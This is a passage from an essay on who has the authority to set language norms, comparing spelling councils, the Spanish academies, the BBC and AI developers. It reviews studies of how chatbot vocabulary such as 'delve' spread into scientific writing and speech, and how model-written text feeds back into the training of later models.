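By its own account, the council (the Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung) then began basing its proposals on how people actually wrote, which reconciled readers and writers to the reform. The 2006 compromise kept "Fluss" but rejoined some of the words the reform had split. *A spelling war with no clear winners*, in The Week, gives the example of "eislaufen" (ice skating), which became one word again. The education ministers approved the changes in March, and they took effect in August. According to the Institut für Deutsche Sprache's *Sprachreport Extra-Ausgabe Juli 2006*, this cleared the way for schools and the media to use the same spelling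 again.

It's hard to tell how much of the peace came from the better procedure and how much from exhaustion after ten years. Some opponents never accepted the result. A Swiss group, SOK (2024), still calls the reform an enormous mistake and complains that politicians interrupted the council's work in 2005. But the experts' proposal of January 1998, to allow many old spellings alongside the new ones, resembled parts of the later compromise. If the ministries had accepted it, they might have avoided much of the dispute.

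### The Spanish academies and their plan for AI

The Spanish academies are older than either of these bodies and cover far more people. The Royal Spanish Academy, founded in 1713, now works with 22 sister academies, most of them in Latin America, on a shared spelling guide, grammar and dictionary. This arrangement suits Spanish because it is a pluricentric language, one with several national standards. Only about a tenth of native Spanish speakers live in Spain, so an academy in Madrid could hardly claim to decide for the rest alone.

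The Spanish-language academies get their mandate from royal charters, national laws and long custom, and speakers don't elect their members. Outside schools and public offices, the academies depend on people choosing to follow them, and sometimes people don't. In their 2010 spelling guide, the academies advised writers to drop the accent that had distinguished "sólo" (only) from "solo" (alone). Many novelists and journalists kept it, including members of the Royal Spanish Academy. In 2023, that academy clarified that writers may use the accent where they think the sentence would otherwise be ambiguous. An appeal would have ended in roughly the same way, but the writers got this result by ignoring the advice for 13 years.

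In 2019, the Royal Spanish Academy began a project on Spanish in artificial intelligence (LEIA, from its Spanish initials). The academy's director, Santiago Muñoz Machado, wanted machines to use Spanish as correctly as people are supposed to. The academy signed up Telefónica, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Twitter as partners and later received a grant from the Spanish government. It was offering a standard for correct Spanish to a whole industry, whereas Iceland's government had gone to one developer to get Icelandic into one model.

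Muñoz Machado has also said that the academy would like to certify machines that use Spanish well, though this doesn't show that it has certified any. Certification would give the academy a new kind of power, because a public body might buy only certified systems, and a company would then have to satisfy the academy to sell to that body.

The assessment behind the certificate would need to pass all three tests of legitimacy. The academy would be judging products made by its own partners, so it would have to publish the questions, the scores and any disagreement among the judges. It would also have to decide which varieties of Spanish to accept. A computer is an "ordenador" in Spain and usually a "computadora" or "computador" in Latin America. "Vosotros", the informal plural "you", is everyday speech in most of Spain and rare in Latin America. A fair assessment would accept Mexican Spanish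 in an answer to a Mexican user. One that only checked for errors listed in the academies' books could penalise a model for writing as millions of people do.

In October 2026 the academies presented a new dictionary, prepared by all 23 of them, as made without AI. This gives readers a useful assurance that people chose each definition and can answer for it, but it doesn't show that those people chose well. A dictionary made with AI could offer the same assurance if named editors reviewed every entry and published their reasons.

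### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have a mandate similar to the BBC's, because each company owns its model and may decide how its chatbot speaks, much as Reith could instruct an announcer. The comparison is weaker when the model writes for someone else. An announcer who said "shee" was using the BBC's pronunciation, but a letter of condolence goes out under the name of the person who asked for it, so the company has no authority over the letter's wording.

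The companies do quite well at publishing their aims. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are both public and give reasons for much of their guidance, whereas the BBC committee rarely explained why it preferred one form of a particular word. But the two documents deal mostly with conduct and manner, such as honesty, warmth and when to refuse. They don't determine whether a model writes "colour", uses "they" for one person or answers dialect in standard English. Raters, sample answers and the training corpus determine most of that, so the published documents leave out many of the decisions that a dictionary's editors would have to defend.

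Neither document records who disagreed with it or how much. A user can rate an answer or write to the company, but the company does not have to reply. From 1930, BBC listeners at least knew that the committee would reconsider a ruling at its next meeting.

### Asking the public

Both companies have asked outsiders for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It later added one of them, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of the Claude models it released.

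In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams grants to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It changed the document on some points and declined to on others.

These exercises do more to improve the companies' procedure than to give them a right to decide. The companies chose the questions, the participants and which results to adopt, so the participants were advisers. That may be enough for gathering advice, and German ministers also chose whom to invite to their 1993 hearing. But neither of the companies' exercises was mainly about usage, and someone who votes that a chatbot should respect all cultures hasn't been asked whether it should reply to Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin.

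A public exercise on usage could cover only the disputed forms and, like the BBC's survey of place names, ask the people most affected. For Singlish, it would ask Singlish speakers, even though they would be a tiny share of a worldwide sample.

### Whether the market is mandate enough

A company might reply that it needs none of this, because its users have already chosen. Nobody has to use ChatGPT, and anyone who dislikes its English can tell it to write differently, save that instruction for later conversations, or switch to Claude, Gemini or an open model. Companies that annoy their users lose money, a more direct penalty than academicians face for a bad ruling. Dictionary readers had a similar choice. Merriam-Webster and American Heritage were private firms, and readers who hated *Webster's Third* could keep the old edition or buy a rival's. A public body with the power to approve a model's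 usage might do more harm than a company with a poor default, since no one could switch to a competitor.

There is good evidence that this pressure sometimes works. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users missed the older model's manner and protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days, faster than any committee could have heard an appeal.

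But those users knew what they had lost. People can complain when a tone they like disappears, but they are much less likely to notice that a model uses "underscore" more than they would, or that it has changed "they" to "she". The reader of a letter may be the one who minds, and that reader wasn't a customer.

Users who notice a form can't always get rid of it either. For a long time, users complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they had told it to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model would now follow that instruction. If it took that long for so many complaints about a visible punctuation mark to have an effect, a dialect speaker's complaint about grammar may take longer. A business that builds its product on a model can also set the style in advance, so a bank customer who dislikes the English of the bank's chatbot would have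 to change banks.

Leaving is also a crude way to vote, because people choose a chatbot for many reasons at once. Suppose that 80% of users would each pay £1 a month for a different default spelling, but that moving to another company would mean worse answers and lost settings, which each of them would pay £5 a month to avoid. None of them would leave, and the company could not tell from its sales that most of its customers disliked the default. It could ask them, but then it would be relying on a survey, and the results would depend on whom it asked and how.

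Even a user who changes chatbots to escape a word may meet it again. *The One-Word Census* found that 105 models shared many favourite answers. By contrast, an owner of *Webster's Second* in 1961 could keep using its labels instead of adopting the new edition's.

The market therefore gives a company a reasonable mandate for choices that its users can see and easily change, but a poor one for hidden defaults, especially those that most companies share. Making the defaults visible would help more than setting up a language academy for chatbots. A developer could list its model's usual choices on a few hundred disputed forms, measure how often the model follows them, and explain each choice or admit that nobody decided it. It could treat the list as provisional and publish the main objections with its replies.

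The BBC did something like this on paper. The committee's index had a white card for "margarine", with the dates of three discussions and the reason Unilever's request had failed.

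## How norms age and change the language they judge

The dates on the BBC's card for "margarine" were useful because a ruling can go out of date within a few years. In 1965, 48% of the American Heritage panel accepted "bus" as a verb, as in "to bus children". By 1970, with school desegregation spreading across the United States, 91% accepted it. The dictionary had been published between those two dates. According to the Washington Examiner, Alma Graham, the dictionary's executive editor, warned her supervisors in 1974 that the printed note on "bus" still did not reflect the change.

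### The votes on "bus" and "hopefully"

A panel's verdict can go out of date because people start using the word differently, the panellists change their minds, or new members join who think differently from the old ones.

New members can't explain most of the rise in the panel's approval of "bus" as a verb. Suppose the editors had replaced 15% of the panel by 1970, which is probably an overestimate, since a little over a tenth had died within a couple of years of publication. If everyone who left had rejected the verb and everyone who joined had accepted it, approval would have risen by 15 percentage points. It rose by 43, so at least 28 points must have come from panellists who changed their minds.

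Acceptance of "hopefully" to mean "it is to be hoped" moved the other way, falling from 44% on the first panel to 20% in 1992. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the dictionary's fifth edition (2011) described opposition as at least as high as in the 1960s. Yet in 1992, 68% of the panel accepted "aggravate" to mean "irritate", and Geoffrey Nunberg told the Stanford University News Service that the panel was generally more liberal than before.

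Meanwhile, the disputed sense of "hopefully" was becoming normal. Language Log's *Hopefully history* counts examples in a large corpus of American texts. The disputed sense made up 1% of all uses of "hopefully" in the 1940s, 35% in the 1960s and 76% in the 2000s.

In Language Log's *Why "Hopefully"?*, Nunberg suggests that objecting to "hopefully" showed that a person read usage guides, because nobody could work out from logic or an ear for English that the word was supposed to be wrong. This would explain why most of the panel accepted "mercifully" in the same position. If he is right, some panellists were voting on what the word revealed about a writer, so its growing popularity gave them no reason to accept it.

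The editors had also changed the test sentence. The first panel judged "Hopefully, we shall complete our work in June", where "we" are the people hoping. The later panel judged "Hopefully, the measure will be adopted", which doesn't identify anyone who hopes. Critics often complained about this, so the second sentence may have drawn more objections even if opinions of the word hadn't changed.

### Changed minds and new members

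Suppose a panel of 100 people votes on a word twice, and approval rises from 40% to 52%. Between the votes, 20 members leave and 20 others join.

| Group | First vote | Second vote | Effect on the panel's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 members who stay | 40% | 45% | 0.8 × 5 = 4 points |
| 20 members who leave, and the 20 who replace them | 40% | 80% | 0.2 × 40 = 8 points |
| Whole panel | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

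A dictionary's editors could truthfully report that its panel had become more tolerant, although two-thirds of the change came from their choice of new members.

The result can still be right, because usage norms in the wider population also change partly as older people die and younger ones take their place. If the 20 new members resemble the writers now starting their careers, the panel is following a real change. But editors may also recruit people for other reasons. In 1992, Nunberg and his colleagues deliberately added linguists, who tend to be more tolerant of disputed usages than other writers.

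For "hopefully", we can work out only part of the answer. The 1992 panel had 173 members, 75 of them new. Even if all 75 rejected the word, at least about 65% of the other 98 must have rejected it for the total to reach 80%. That is more than the 56% of the first panel. But many of the first panellists had died by then, so the 98 were partly a different group. The publisher's archives in Boston hold many ballots from the panel's final years, and a researcher could use any that identify the voter to separate the effect of members changing their minds from the effect of new members joining.

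Developers of language models can replace their judges much more completely. If a company moves its rating work to a new contractor in another country, it may keep none of the original raters. If none remain, a change in the ratings is not evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

### Whether authorities change usage

The campaign against "hopefully" mostly failed. Language Log's *The H-word* dates its start to 1965, when the Saturday Review, the New Yorker and the New York Times all denounced the word. Use of the word kept growing for decades, though it might have grown faster without the campaign.

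They had more success where an editor could enforce the rule. The Associated Press, whose style guide many American newspapers follow, accepted "hopefully" only in April 2012, and the New York Times still planned no change. *The H-word* found several examples in New York Times headlines, but a reader pointed out that they all came from the paper's blogs. A rule can survive in print for years after the people applying it have stopped believing in it. Ralph Hickok, a copy editor who commented on Nunberg's article, had worked for five newspapers and enforced many rules that he disagreed with entirely.

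A more successful rule concerns "which" and "that". American usage guides tell writers to prefer "the report that she wrote" to "the report which she wrote", and to keep "which" for clauses set off by commas. The linguist Lars Hinrichs and two colleagues compared published texts from 1961 with texts from the early 1990s and found a large shift from "which" to "that", led by American English. The rule probably contributed, but so did a general move towards informal writing, because "that" is more conversational.

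Software can enforce this kind of rule even on people who have no editor. Anne Curzan, the linguist who served on the American Heritage panel, has argued that Microsoft Word's grammar checker deserves attention as a powerful prescriptive force. It marks supposed errors as people write, and most users don't know who decided they were errors.

Publishers can also change the language that people read without persuading other writers to follow a rule. Around 1970, Graham and a colleague used computers to study 10,000 passages from American schoolbooks. Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by almost four to one. In a smaller sample, only 3–4% of the uses of "he" referred to a person of unspecified sex, so the imbalance arose mainly because the books were mostly about men and boys. The publisher then set out to balance the sexes in its dictionaries and textbooks, and others followed. This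 changed what children read, though Skinner's account doesn't measure whether it changed how they wrote.

### Model vocabulary in scientific writing

Language models also supply text directly, and their effect on scientific writing was sudden. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of the Covid pandemic that compare actual deaths with the number expected. They counted words in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts and projected the 2021–2022 trend forward to estimate how common each word would have been in 2024 without ChatGPT.

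"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in about 11 times as many. The pandemic had also made many words more common, but these were mainly subject words, such as "respiratory". The 2024 list was almost entirely style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Kobak and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of abstracts had gone through a language model. The true share could be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words.

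Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to the full text of about 1.2 million papers. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. Without language models, 67 abstracts in every 100 would have lacked the word, and 17 of those had gained it. If models edit abstracts with and without the word equally often, they must have edited at least 17/67 of them, or 25%. In general:

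share edited by a model ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Using many words together raises this minimum. By the end of 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help.

The calculation assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. Suppose the trend predicts that 80% of papers will contain at least one word from a list, and 97.8% do. The formula gives 0.178/0.20, or 89%. If people had meanwhile picked up some of these words themselves, so that 90% of papers would have contained one anyway, the answer would be 0.078/0.10, or 78%. The method can't distinguish a scientist who has started to like "underscore" from one who accepted it from ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues think direct editing has had the larger effect. Their estimates also roughly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers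 said they used language models to help with writing.

The effect was larger where fewer people are native speakers of English. For papers published in 2025, the estimate was 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for other countries. Before 2023, papers from the other countries used the marker words much less often, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally. Some of the gap in the estimates may exist because native speakers notice and delete words that models overuse, as Kobak and colleagues had suggested about their own results.

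*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) provides more evidence that models caused these changes. It describes a study of 4,820 student reports written between 2016 and 2025. The reports' vocabulary and formality shifted after ChatGPT was released, and several of the same changes appeared when the researchers had GPT rewrite the older reports.

Models are less reliable at identifying which words are typical of their own writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tested 80 words, some of which ChatGPT had named as typical of language models. "Underscore" and its related forms rose from 0.8% of articles in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, but some of ChatGPT's suggestions, including "moreover" and "furthermore", had become less common.

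### Model vocabulary in speech

A scientist can leave "underscore" in a paper without ever using it in conversation, so researchers have studied unscripted podcasts to find out whether people have adopted such words themselves.

For *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek collected 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers from before and after 2022. Twenty of the words they were looking for appeared in the transcripts, and these became about 23% more common on a weighted average. The use of 87 words with similar meanings rose by only 3%, which could be chance. "Surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly, and the rise in "delve" was not significant.

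Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that "align" may have risen only because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. The mix of podcasts also changed. Each podcast contributed as many episodes after 2022 as before, but Lex Fridman's episodes became much longer. By the published word counts, his podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones. Some of the increase could therefore reflect the vocabulary of Fridman and his guests, much as new members can change a panel's vote.

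*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a far larger study that deals with some of these problems. Its data have since been extended to April 2026. The researchers analysed 824,634 episodes, using software to exclude monologues and speech that sounded scripted.

The study compares each word with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The mixture is chosen so that its use rose and fell with the word's before ChatGPT's release. If the two then diverge, the gap is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

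Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than its synthetic control predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 22–63%. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the result for education was not quite statistically significant. Use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. "Underscore" clearly declined in podcasts even as it spread through journals, which is a good reason not to treat published writing as a record of how people talk.

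The timing also suggests that ChatGPT was the cause. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's actual release date, they found no similar jump. But their sample doesn't follow the same speakers over time, and podcasts may have invited different guests after 2022. Dropping the channels that used "delve" most made little difference, which makes a change in guests a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

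Researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which they had secretly told which of two words to use, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

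Because the word each participant saw was chosen at random, this is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence what people say a few minutes later. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, and everyone already knew the word "mug". People also copy one another's words to about the same degree. Together, the podcasts and the experiment make it likely that ChatGPT changed how some people speak, at least for a while and mainly in circles where many people used it.

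### The reaction against "delve"

The rise of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024. By the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, the word's frequency was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample of all kinds of podcast. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their synthetic controls.

Written English shows a similar split. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that use of "delve" dropped sharply in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT favours the word. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but few people associate with it, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors were editing out the words they recognised as typical of ChatGPT.

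*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, also finds that "delve" and similar words peaked in 2024 and then declined, but argues that they declined because newer models had stopped producing them. Its main reason is that some marker words declined and others didn't, but writers who avoided only the notorious words would produce the same pattern.

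Both explanations are probably partly right. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models. But if people had merely stopped picking the word up from ChatGPT, its use in speech should have returned to about where it started. The fall below that level suggests some speakers were avoiding it. Newer models may also have contributed, since Yakura and colleagues report that later versions remove "delve" when they edit text.

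"Hopefully" had gone through something similar. The usage writer Bryan Garner called it a "skunked term" and advised writers to avoid it because some readers would think less of them for using it. People objected to both "hopefully" and "delve" because of what the words seemed to reveal about the writer. But objections to "hopefully" never made it rare, whereas the use of "delve" fell within about two years. "Delve" was a much less common word with easy substitutes such as "explore", and the companies whose models had spread it could also reduce its use.

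### When model text becomes training text

Text that people write with a model's help can end up in the next model's training data. This can exaggerate the first model's preferences, to an extent that depends on how much human writing remains in the data.

In the earlier example, tuning with a β of 0.1 raised a model's use of a form from 10% to 23% because 52.4% of raters preferred it. If half of the next corpus comes from that model and half from people, who still use the form 10% of the time, the form makes up about 16% of the corpus, and tuning on the same preference raises the second model's use of it to 34%. If the process repeats with the same mix, the third model reaches 42%, and the figure levels off at about 57%. If only a fifth of each corpus comes from the previous model, it levels off at about 30%. With no human text, it would approach 100%.

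Developers can weaken this loop by filtering out model text, although they can't always recognise it. The calculation also assumes that people keep using the form 10% of the time. Yakura and colleagues point out that if people pick up a model's words, new human writing is no longer an independent check on the model. A few chatbots talk to very many people, so they can have more influence than any single speaker, even on people who never use them.

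Raters' tastes can change too. At the end of Yakura and colleagues' experiment, participants had to choose between the two words for each object, and they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. A rater's task is similar, and if professional raters respond the same way, they will tend to reward a model for habits it already has.

Raters may also react against those habits, as some participants in Juzek and Ward's 2024 experiment seem to have done with "delve". If the share of raters who prefer the form fell from 52.4% to 47.6%, tuning would reduce its use from 10% to 4% instead of raising it to 23%. A word could therefore go from overused to rare between one model and the next without anyone at the company deciding it should. Outsiders can't tell from GPT-5's output whether this happened to "delve" or OpenAI discouraged the word on purpose.

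### Asking the same questions again

The American Heritage Dictionary appeared in new editions in 1982, 1992, 2000 and 2011, so readers waited 8 to 13 years for a full revision. ChatGPT has changed much more often. GPT-3.5 was its free model for about 18 months, until GPT-4o replaced it in May 2024, and GPT-5 followed 15 months later. Thousands of small choices can change at once with each new model. A dictionary's readers can compare the old note on "hopefully" with the new one, but a chatbot's users get no list of the words it now uses more or less often.

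Between releases, a model has the opposite problem, because its habits stay largely fixed while usage changes, like the printed note on "bus". A business that builds an older model into its own product may keep those habits in circulation even longer.

A developer could track these changes by choosing a few hundred disputed forms and testing them at regular intervals with the same sentences. The developer would need several comparisons, because no single one can separate the causes of a change.

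| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| The same judges, asked again | Changed minds |
| New judges and departing ones, asked the same questions at the same time | The effect of replacing members |
| Recordings of unscripted speech from different years | Changes in how people talk |
| Successive models, given the same writing tasks | Changes in the model's habits |

Asking the same judges again is also an efficient way to detect change. Suppose 200 people vote twice, and 20 switch from rejecting a form to accepting it while 8 switch the other way. Approval rises by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the change is probably real. If opinion were about evenly divided and two separate groups of 200 had voted, the margin would be nearly 10 points, and a 6-point difference could easily be chance.

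A fixed list has drawbacks. Judges may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. If the writing tasks become public, they may enter the training data, and the next model may do unusually well on them. The developer could keep some tasks private to check for this. It would also have to add new disputes as they arise and report them separately so they don't distort comparisons with earlier years.

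Developers have an advantage over dictionary editors because they can keep old reward models and use them to score new sentences. Dictionary editors can't ask the American Heritage panel of 1964 what it thinks of "delve". If an old reward model and a new one score the same pair of sentences differently, the company at least knows that its standard has changed, and can ask its raters whether they agree.
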